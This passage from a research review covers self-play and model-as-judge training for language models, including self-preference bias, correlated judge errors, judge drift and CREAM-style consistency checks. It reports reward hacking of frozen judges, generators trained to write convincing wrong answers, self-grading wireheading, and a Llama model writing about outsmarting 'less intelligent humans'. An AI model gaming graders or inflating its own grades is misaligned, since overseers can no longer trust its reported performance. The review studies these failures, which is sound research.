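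Larger coder models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Training only the solver reduced Qwen2.5-7B's 7-point gain by 1.4 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on rewarding the proposer. None of the ablations removed the code check, so they can't show how much it contributed. Pu and colleagues later varied the data gate and the solver's reward separately in a similar loop.

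In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested whether Absolute Zero gives a model new abilities. They measured the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, using coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The trained models did better than the untrained ones when $k$ was small but slightly worse when $k$ was large, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. This pattern suggests sharpening, in which training mainly makes the model more likely to produce correct answers it could already find with enough attempts.

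A code executor certifies that a program produces a certain output from a certain input. It can't certify that the problem is worth solving. A program that shuffles the letters of a word 40 times has an exact answer and may defeat the solver often enough to earn the proposer a high reward, but solving it mostly takes careful bookkeeping. (A proof checker has the same limit, because it can certify a proof of a pointless theorem.)

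Controlling difficulty doesn't solve this problem. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) argues that a proposer rewarded for difficulty settles on a few familiar kinds of problem that reliably score well. Mishra added a reward for rarely visited topics and beat R-Zero by 4 points on a set of competition problems. Mishra's loop used majority votes instead of code execution, but Absolute Zero's proposer reward doesn't measure variety either.

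The executor also does not check the reasoning that comes before an answer. *Absolute Zero* reports that Llama-3.1-8B, during training, wrote of aiming to "outsmart" intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". The reward did not penalize such text as long as the final answer was correct.

### Evidence from documents

A document can supply facts about history or astronomy that a Python interpreter can't. In SPICE, one model plays both roles with shared weights. As proposer, it reads a passage of up to about 6,000 tokens and writes a question and an answer taken from the passage. As solver, it sees only the question and earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches. The proposer can therefore ask about things the model wouldn't know without the passage.

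Liu, Jin and colleagues used 20,000 documents, half of them on mathematics and half on general subjects. If the solver succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(p(1-p)-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

An invalid question earns −0.1. The table compares this reward with Absolute Zero's.

| Correct attempts out of eight | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
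| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.04 |

Aiming for a 50% success rate isn't clearly better. When Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero a reward that peaks there, its validation accuracy fell by 2%. Liu and colleagues report 44.9% for their own reward and 40.7% for Absolute Zero's. But their scores for Absolute Zero's reward match those of their separate Absolute Zero baseline on all 11 benchmarks, so both sets probably come from the same run. That run also lacked documents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

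The main results are average scores in per cent on mathematics and general reasoning:

| Model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE scored highest on all four models, by 2.2 to 4.2 points. To measure how much the documents contributed, Liu and colleagues ran the loop on Qwen3-4B-Base without them. The model scored 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without. It had scored 35.8% before training, so 4.9 of the 8.1 points it gained didn't require documents.

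These figures need independent replication. The score without documents again matches the Absolute Zero baseline's, and the full method scores 43.9% in this test but 44.9% in the main results. For OctoThinker-8B, SPICE's score exactly matches the best competing score on six of the 11 benchmarks, which would be unusual for separate training runs.

A document can support a fact without supporting the reasoning that connects it to a question. One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Late in training, the proposer used it to write a question about an alien moon that orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The question asked for the distance to the star, and the attached answer was the Earth–Sun distance, 149.6 million km. The geometry does give roughly that figure, but the alien moon was not in the passage, and no outside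 check confirmed the calculation.

The question also had four options, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time. Early in training, the solver reasoned that stars are "maybe 1000 times farther" away than moons and chose the wrong option. If that guess had matched the attached answer, it would have earned the full reward.

Wrong labels could also make the proposer seem to improve. When Liu and colleagues tested questions from later proposers on a fixed solver, its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. They interpret this as the proposer learning to generate harder questions, but questions with wrong answers attached would also lower the success rate.

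## Whether shared errors come from shared weights or from seeing the answer

A self-judge may approve a wrong answer because it has the same weights as the generator and would make the same mistake itself. It may also do so because of anchoring, where seeing an answer biases the judge's own view of what is correct. If shared weights are the cause, using a different model as the judge should reduce false positives. The same model should judge well if the cause is anchoring and it works out its own answer before considering the generator's.

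### Own errors with the author hidden

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are especially lenient towards their own mistakes. Six open vision-language models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answered five sets of questions about medical images. Each model then judged the wrong answers from all six, in a fresh conversation that didn't show who had written the answer. This produced 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers.

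Raw acceptance rates would be misleading here, because some judges are lenient towards everyone and some models write errors that fool everyone. Jin and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates these influences together:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_v+\gamma_g+\delta_d+\sigma_v\,\mathbf 1[g=v]+u_q+u_i+u_{q,v}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that judge $v$ accepts a wrong answer from generator $g$ in dataset $d$. The first three terms capture the judge's general leniency, how readily judges accept that generator's errors, and differences between datasets. The $u$ terms are random effects that adjust for each question, each input, and each combination of question and judge. The question-and-judge term allows for one judge accepting almost any answer to a particular question.

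The remaining term, $\sigma_v$, applies only when the judge wrote the answer itself. The odds ratio $e^{\sigma_v}$ is the factor by which authorship multiplies the odds of acceptance. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of other models' errors (odds of 1.5). An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise that to 78% for its own errors, and one of 8.53 would raise it to 93%.

The table shows the odds ratios with their 95% confidence intervals. For each judge, the last two columns show the extra share of its own answers that it accepted in a separate test on 1,200 answers, half of them right.

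| Judge | Odds ratio, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance, own right answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 36.0 | 10.0 |
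| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 13.0 | 14.0 |

All six judges favoured their own wrong answers, even when the author was hidden, but they also favoured their own right ones. The extra acceptance averaged 17.6 points for wrong answers and 10.5 for right ones, a difference of 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). Gemma-4 contributes much of that difference, and the other five models average about 3 points. So a general preference for the model's own answers could explain more than half of the extra acceptance of wrong ones.

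That preference may have a cause other than style. Other models' right answers include some to questions the judge couldn't solve itself, whereas its own right answers don't. A judge that compared each answer with its own view would therefore favour its own answers, both right and wrong. Jin and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism, and their comparison can't separate the effect of the weights from that of anything else particular to one model.

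### Judges from other families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a different judge helps in practice, using 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, sudoku and general knowledge. It measured "verifier gain", the paper's term for the generation–verification gap when a judge only accepts or rejects.

Among the 21 models trained further after the base stage, gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when it checked another model from its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Gains were also smaller when the generator's and judge's own solutions were more alike. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept them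 from models in other families.

Some of this pattern would appear even if shared weights did no harm. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points by checking its own answers, but it could add far more by checking a weaker model's. Its remaining mistakes are also on hard questions, where any judge of similar ability would struggle. Jin and colleagues' regression is better evidence that models have particular trouble catching their own errors, because it adjusts for the question and the generator.

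Lu and colleagues suggest that another reason self-checking adds little to recent reasoning models is that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This may leave few errors that a second check by the same model can catch. The phrase counts are consistent with this explanation but aren't a test of it.

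A different judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

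On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. Much of the overlap therefore remains after switching to another company's model, and it may grow as models improve.

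Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because one wrong option may seem especially plausible. An error in the answer key would have the same effect, since two models that both chose the truly correct option would be counted as sharing a mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for plausible wrong options by comparing how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. A small exploratory check in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 and the two smaller of three Claude models shared confident wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

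### Trained errors in front of other judges

These studies use errors from models that were not trained to score well with a judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B learned to write wrong answers that it accepted when acting as the judge. The paper tested whether these errors would also fool models that played no part in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after the self-play run on school mathematics.

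| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Acceptance of right answers minus acceptance of wrong ones, before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 36 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 |

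Every judge accepted wrong answers more often after training, so shared weights can't be the whole cause. They may still be part of it, since the rate rose by 20 to 25 points for the Qwen judges, compared with 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. Gemma's rate had less room to rise, though, because it already accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers.

Using a different judge during training also helped somewhat, but the developer would still greatly overestimate the generator's accuracy. The judge–truth gap reached 40 points when Llama supplied the reward, compared with 61 when Qwen3-4B judged itself on the same subset of questions.

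### Why a vote adds little protection

A panel that required three model families to agree accepted 55% of the trained errors, barely less than Llama accepted alone, and the average over three training runs was 65%. If the three judges' mistakes had been unrelated, the panel would have accepted 47%. Most of the failure therefore came from how often each judge accepted errors individually, and the overlap between their mistakes added 8 points.

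Overlap between the judges' errors mattered more when the generator had not been trained against a judge. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma all accepted the same 16% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

Zhou explains the overlap with a model in which all the judges respond to one signal $s$, how plausible an answer looks. Let $q_i(s)$ be the probability that judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with plausibility $s$. Take a panel of three judges that must all agree. If each $q_i$ rises with $s$, and the judges' mistakes are otherwise unrelated, the panel's false-positive rate satisfies

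$$\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{panel}}=\mathbb E[q_1q_2q_3]\ \ge\ \mathbb E[q_1]\,\mathbb E[q_2]\,\mathbb E[q_3]$$

Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over all wrong answers, so the right-hand side is the product of the three judges' own false-positive rates.

Suppose half of the wrong answers are clumsy and half are convincing, and each of three judges accepts 15% of the clumsy ones and 95% of the convincing ones. Each judge's false-positive rate is then 55%. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer only 17% of the time. Instead, all three accept 43% of the wrong answers, nearly all of them convincing. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, all three judges accept 86% of them, and a majority accepts 99%.

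The same holds for any voting rule under which an extra "accept" vote never makes an answer less likely to pass. More plausible errors can't make such a panel stricter. When Zhou also used the unanimous panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that had no part in the reward, that share rose from 56% to 85%, while true accuracy stayed the same.

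Under this mathematics, some panels can still be useful. Twenty judges who each accept 95% of convincing errors would unanimously accept only 36% of them. But if each judge accepts 97% of right answers, requiring unanimity would also reject nearly half of those. A better option is a judge that responds to something other than plausibility, such as a program that runs the code. Zhou's model doesn't cover this kind of judge.

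### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then kept Qwen3-4B as the judge and changed what it had to do before its verdict.

| Procedure | Wrong answers accepted after self-play |
|---|---|
| Score the shown answer | 90.6% |
| Score it, with an instruction to recompute the solution and reject if unsure | 71.9% |
| Write its own answer first, with the generator's answer still visible | 1.2% |
| Solve the problem without seeing the generator's answer | 1.0% |

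The middle two figures come from 128 questions and the others from the full test set of 1,319. In the last two procedures, the judge accepts only if its own answer matches the generator's, so a persuasive solution isn't enough. The blind judge still accepted 97% of right answers. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, accepting only 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to answer first.

An inequality that Zhou calls the independence bound explains why this works. Suppose the judge reaches its answer without any influence from the generator's and accepts only an exact match. To accept a wrong answer, it must produce that same wrong answer itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

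$$\mathrm{FPR}=\Pr(\text{judge wrong})\times\Pr(\text{same wrong answer}\mid\text{both wrong})\ \le\ 1-\text{solving accuracy}$$

All of these probabilities refer to problems that the generator got wrong. Zhou puts the judge's accuracy in solving them at 93%, so the judge can give the same wrong answer as the generator at most 7% of the time. The measured rate is only 1.2% because two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem usually differ. At these figures, about one in six of the judge's errors would match the generator's.

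Zhou concludes that the shown answer anchored the judge, because 71.9% is far above the 7% ceiling. By the same reasoning, Zhou estimates that at least 1.2 bits of information about the shown answer leaked into the judge's supposedly independent solution. But both claims assume that the judge could solve 93% of the problems while grading, and the standard grading set-up limited its reply to 256 tokens. With its reasoning suppressed, the same network solves only 20–30% of these problems. At that accuracy, the ceiling would be at least 70%, and a rate of 71.9% would be weak evidence of anchoring.

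The judge may have been swayed by the answer it was shown, or it may never have worked the problem out. The answer-first result favours the second, simpler explanation, because the judge's own answer was right 97% of the time even with the wrong answer in view. Seeing a wrong answer rarely misled the judge once it worked the problem out. An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to give both judges equal room to reason.

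Zhou's repeat with Gemma-3-12B as the generator has the same problem. On the runs where training had inflated the scores, Qwen3-4B accepted 62–64% of wrong answers when it scored them and at most 1% when it solved the problems first. Zhou limited it to 256 tokens for scoring and 2,048 for solving, with reasoning turned on.

Whatever the cause, the procedure kept working during training. Zhou rewarded Qwen3-4B for matching the blind judge's answers, and over three runs the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. When the ordinary judge supplied the reward, the false-positive rate on the same questions had risen from 65% to 89%. Accuracy stayed about flat, so the blind judge's reward prevented inflated scores but did not make the generator better at mathematics.

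### When the judge can't solve the problem

A judge that answers the question itself first loses the advantage that supporters of self-judging count on, which is that checking is easier than solving. Song and colleagues' largest model, for example, solved few sudoku puzzles but could still filter out some of its wrong grids.

Zhou found this limit when testing judges on programming problems. In the best-of-16 test, each judge chose among programs written by Qwen3-1.7B, either directly or after sketching its own algorithm. The table shows the judge–truth gap for the chosen programs.

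| Judge | Gap when judging directly (points) | Gap after sketching a solution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | not measured | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | not measured | 22.5 |

Sketching a solution first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. It helped the 8-billion-parameter judge but left a gap of 23 points, and the 14-billion-parameter judge did no better. Requiring a complete, runnable program instead of a sketch had similar results.

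The independence bound doesn't cover these judges. Two correct programs can look entirely different, so the judge can't compare them by exact match and has to assess the generator's code itself. The same is true of essays and research plans. Zhou leaves such open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that a judge might commit to a rubric or a set of tests in advance.

Jin and colleagues had models answer medical-image questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 1,503 cases, the new answer was right only 8% of the time, and 76% of the time it repeated the earlier error or was compatible with it. Using this procedure for judging raised the average false-positive rate from 68–76% to 83–95%, depending on the dataset.

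This agrees with Zhou's inequality, which limits the false-positive rate to 92% for a judge that solves 8% of the problems. The judge's rate comes close to that limit because it tends to repeat the generator's error. The highest rates exceed 92%, but they come from a larger set of answers, and the judge compares meanings instead of exact text. Having the judge answer first removes the influence of the shown answer but leaves errors that both roles would make anyway.

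A judge with the same weights can still check an answer better if it answers a different question. In Jin and colleagues' method, MirageCheck, the model first produces a rival answer without seeing the one it accepted. It then turns the disagreement into a neutral question about the image, such as whether a bright area lies to the left or right of the midline. A fresh copy of the model answers that question from the image without seeing either answer. Finally, the model decides which answer the observation supports, without being told which was the original.

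MirageCheck lowered the average false-positive rate to 39.5%. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) also rose, from about 55.5% to 61.2%, so the judge wasn't just rejecting more answers. Random guessing would score 50%, so even the improved judge was weak. But the model's weights didn't change, so some of the original false acceptances came from how the model checked answers rather than from anything fixed in its weights.

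### Errors in the model's own turn

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) appears to find a much stronger effect of authorship. Tsui placed the same error in either the model's own turn or the user's message, then measured how often the model reached the right answer. In one example, the model corrects the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appears in the user's message, but not when it appears in the model's own turn.

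The "blind spot" is the share of its success that the model loses when the error is in its own turn:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when an error is in its own turn rather than in a user's message. For example, a model that corrects 60% of errors in a user's message but only 21% in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models could often correct their errors but didn't do so unprompted. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

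Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Ordinary instruction data contains almost no examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it, but reasoning data contains many. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Tsui and Jin and colleagues tested different kinds of error, which can explain why their results seem to conflict. Tsui inserted mistakes that the model could often detect, so the position of the text made a large difference. Jin and colleagues used mistakes that the models had made themselves. Their judges saw every answer in a fresh conversation with the author hidden, which should have removed the blind spot, yet they still favoured their own errors. Hiding the author gives a model no new evidence that an answer it rates as correct is wrong.

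Tsui's follow-up supports this reading. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own real errors when these were presented as someone else's. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, since a model may miss an error it could recognize under another prompt.

Pan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 graded its essays more accurately in a fresh conversation, which the position of the text would explain. Position can't explain much of the failure in Zhou's self-play run, because the judge there already read each answer as a student's work.

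## Whether the judge should be frozen or trained alongside the generator

A developer who uses a model as the judge must also decide whether to update the judge's weights during training. A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout, but the generator can learn to exploit its errors, or improve until the judge can no longer tell good answers from better ones. A judge trained alongside the generator might keep up with it, but might also drift towards approving whatever the generator writes.

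### How a generator outgrows or exploits a frozen judge

*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on language models for chemistry, gives the usual reason for freezing the judge. If the reward keeps changing, it becomes unclear which of the generator's choices earned it, and training can become unstable. The paper also treats freezing as an experimental control, because any improvement must then come from the generator.

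A frozen judge keeps making the same errors, so the generator can learn to exploit them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained generators on medical and science questions with one of two frozen judges. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of reference judges on 76–82% of verdicts, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. The generator trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end. Even so, throughout training the panel rejected some of the criteria that the stronger judge newly marked as met.

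A frozen judge can also stop providing a training signal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same model against several deliberately weakened judges, while an exact checker scored every answer. One judge graded only the final decision and ignored the reasons for it. The model soon got every decision right, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward and their advantages were zero. This happened in 137 of 150 training steps. The judge's reward reached 100%, but the true score barely changed, from 0.73 before training to 0.71 after. Training with the exact checker raised it to 0.87.

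Some errors in a frozen judge are harmless. In those experiments, the model exploited the judge's leniency only towards behaviour it could produce. A harmless error can therefore become harmful once the generator learns to write answers that trigger it.

*When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge but limits its influence. The judge's score only adjusts a reward based on agreement among the generator's answers. When the judge's raw score was the whole reward, its noise and biases had more effect, and the generator settled too early on whatever the judge preferred.

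### Three ways a judge can change

When the generator and judge share the same weights, every update to the generator also changes the judge, but those updates are not designed to improve its judgment. A developer can also train the judge on its own verdicts, for example by asking it which of two gradings is better and treating its choice as correct. Another option is to train it on labels from other sources, such as experts, a program, or knowledge of how each answer was produced.

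The source of the labels matters because of how a judge learns from pairs. Let $J(x,y)$ be the judge's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $y^+$ be the answer labelled as better. A common loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=J(x,y^+)-J(x,y^-)$$

Training raises $\Delta$, the judge's score for the preferred answer $y^+$ minus its score for the rejected one, with a gradient of size $1-\sigma(\Delta)$. Suppose the judge scores the worse answer one point above the better one. If an expert labels the pair correctly, $\Delta$ is −1 and a gradient of size 0.73 moves the scores towards the correct order. If the judge supplies the label itself, the worse answer becomes $y^+$, so $\Delta$ is +1 and a gradient of size 0.27 widens the gap in favour of the worse answer.

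### When the grade itself is the reward

The most direct way to make a judge lenient is to reward the model for the grade it gives itself. Africa and Ting (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means raising a reward by manipulating how it is measured instead of by doing the task.

Their theoretical argument is short. Suppose the model can always give itself the maximum grade of 1, while honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ per round. Let $Q$ be the total reward that the model can expect after a choice, with each later round discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The most it can earn in later rounds is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so

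$$Q(\text{top grade})-Q(\text{honest work})\ \ge\ \Big(1+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)-\Big(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

Giving itself the top grade is therefore always the better choice under this reward, however much the model values the future.

In the experiments, the model wrote an answer and then graded it. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The "Honest" condition used the same prompts but based the reward on a reference answer, so any difference between the two must come from whether the grade was used as the reward. A control condition used the reference reward and no self-grade.

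On one-sentence news summaries, the reward for Llama-3.1-8B under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. Accuracy here is ROUGE, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference summary, so a good summary can score low. Part of the inflation in both conditions may therefore come from comparing two different scales, so the difference between the conditions is better evidence that rewarding the grade did harm.

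Inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20 when the task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative. On single-digit arithmetic, Mistral-7B inflated its grades but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may pursue the task and the inflated grade as separate sources of reward. But correct answers earned nothing extra under Selfgrade, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do some arithmetic and the training didn't destroy that ability.

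The wireheading result is an extreme case, from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks. Few self-play methods reward a model this directly for the grade it gives. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, the grades only select which answers to train on, and the judge earns no reward for grading generously. Any drift in the judge has to come indirectly, through the weights it shares with the generator.

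### Judges trained on their own verdicts

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to keep a self-judge improving without new outside labels. It extended Yuan and colleagues' loop with a third role for the same model, a meta-judge that compares gradings. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' human-derived grading examples. The judge's training then worked as follows:

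1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and grades every answer 11 times.
2. For each prompt, the researchers select the answer whose grades vary the most.
3. Acting as meta-judge, the model compares the gradings of that answer in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders.
4. Each grading receives an Elo rating, as in chess, based on these comparisons.
5. The gradings with the highest and lowest ratings become a DPO pair for training the judge.

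The generator was trained on pairs of answers, as before. Over four rounds, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. When the judge wasn't trained, it reached 35.5%.

The judge improved much less. On 170 pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4, the final model agreed with the labels 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original Llama model, a difference of two or three pairs. The extra training may still have stopped the judge from getting worse, because the final model from ordinary self-rewarding agreed only 53.0% of the time.

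Meanwhile, the meta-judge developed strong biases after a single round of training:

| Meta-judge's preference | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Grading with the higher score | 63% | 98% |
| Grading shown first, all pairs | 44% | 68% |
| Grading shown first, when both scores are equal | 48% | 88% |

A meta-judge that nearly always prefers the higher score trains the judge to give high scores regardless of answer quality. After two rounds, the judge's average score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five. The scored answers all came from the original Llama model, so the rise came from a more lenient judge, not better answers.

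Higher scores don't necessarily harm the generator, because DPO uses only the order of the answers. But as scores approach the maximum, the judge has less room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds, and describe the meta-judge's bias toward the first position as an obstacle to further improvement. The judge could still change in the remaining rounds because it shares weights with the generator.

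In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) use the model's previous version to check its current judgments. They considered their Llama models, which have about 7 billion parameters, too weak to grade answers reliably in writing, so the judge's score is the log of the ratio of the current model's probability for an answer to the original model's, as in DPO.

In each round, the current and previous versions both rank five answers to every prompt. The consistency rate $C$ is the average share of pairs that they put in the same order. Five answers form ten pairs, so if the two versions agree on eight of them, $C$ is 0.8 for that prompt. The training loss then combines the chosen order with its reverse:

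$$L=C\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+,y^-)+(1-C)\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^-,y^+)$$

If the two versions agree on half of the pairs, the two terms have equal weight and the label favors neither response. In ordinary self-rewarding with Llama-3, the agreement rate between successive versions was 0.39 in the first comparison. With CREAM, it was 0.73 and then 0.92.

The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks before and after two rounds of preference training. The external reward model also had access to the correct answers for the training questions.

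| Model | Before | Ordinary self-rewarding | CREAM | External reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 80.2% | 80.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama-2 | 49.4% | 40.1% | 50.5% | 59.4% |

CREAM prevented Llama-2's collapse but improved on the starting model by only about a point, compared with ten points for the external judge. For Llama-3, CREAM did slightly better than the external judge. A consistency check can reduce the damage from unstable judgments, but it can't detect an error that both versions of the model make. Even with CREAM, the model ranked pairs correctly no more than 70% of the time.

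Self-rewarding can also lose its training signal for a reason that has little to do with the judge's errors. As the generator improves, its best and worst answers become more alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B using scores from GPT-4o-mini. Over four rounds, the score difference between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. The direction of a DPO update is

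$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$$

If the two answers have nearly the same internal representation, these gradients almost cancel, and the model learns little from the pair.

The researchers' remedy is to take the two answers from different versions of the model. They take the rejected answer from the original model if its worst answer scores below the current model's worst. They also train a temporary model one step ahead and use its best answer as the chosen one if it scores higher than the current model's best. Two rounds of this take about as much computation as four ordinary ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 29.4% with this method and 19.7% with ordinary self-rewarding. But the current model still assigns the scores, so a larger difference between the answers doesn't guarantee that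 the chosen one is better.

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) uses a simulation to illustrate how the judge's speed and its labels could both matter. The generator writes sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, and each of the 4,096 possible outputs has a fixed, hidden quality. The judge is a separate small network that starts with partial information about this quality. Because there are so few outputs, Sarr can calculate the true average quality exactly.

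| Judge | Final average quality | Rank correlation between judge and true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every generator update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per ten generator updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Updated slowly, with a few true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Continuously corrected with true labels | 2.21 | 0.99 |

The frozen judge stayed more accurate than the fast-moving one, but the generator ended up hardly better. In the fast-moving loop, the generator soon wrote almost the same output every time, so the judge learned from an ever narrower range of examples. Slower judge updates gave the generator more time to explore. The simulation involves no language, and Sarr reports the best of several settings for the slower judges, so the results are weak evidence of how fast a real judge should change.

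### Labels that don't depend on the judge

In ordinary training with human feedback, developers sometimes retrain the reward model on new human judgments after each round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that exploitation of the reward model tends to decrease over these rounds as it gets closer to the true preferences. Retraining a judge can therefore make it harder to exploit if the new labels are informative.

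Correct labels don't prevent every failure when one network is both generator and judge. In *$V_1$* (2026), a model writes solutions and learns to judge them, with a reward based on whether each solution is correct. The model can collapse into producing wrong solutions that are easy to reject, and the judge gets a high reward for rejecting them without learning anything useful. $V_1$ therefore trains the judge only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

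*J-Zero* trains its judge on pairs of answers, labeling one as better based on how the two were produced. It uses two kinds of pairs. In a role-asymmetry pair, the proposer and the solver answer the same problem, and the solver's answer is labeled better because only the solver has been trained to answer such problems. In a subtask-amplification pair, the proposer splits a problem into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer is labeled better than the solver's direct answer.

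Neither label depends on the judge's opinion, so the judge can't simply confirm its own biases. But the assumed ranking can be wrong. To measure how often, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better, showing it the answers in both orders and dropping inconsistent verdicts. It agreed with 87.9% of the role-asymmetry labels in the first round, but only about 66% later. The researchers attribute the drop to harder problems, on which the solver's advantage is smaller.

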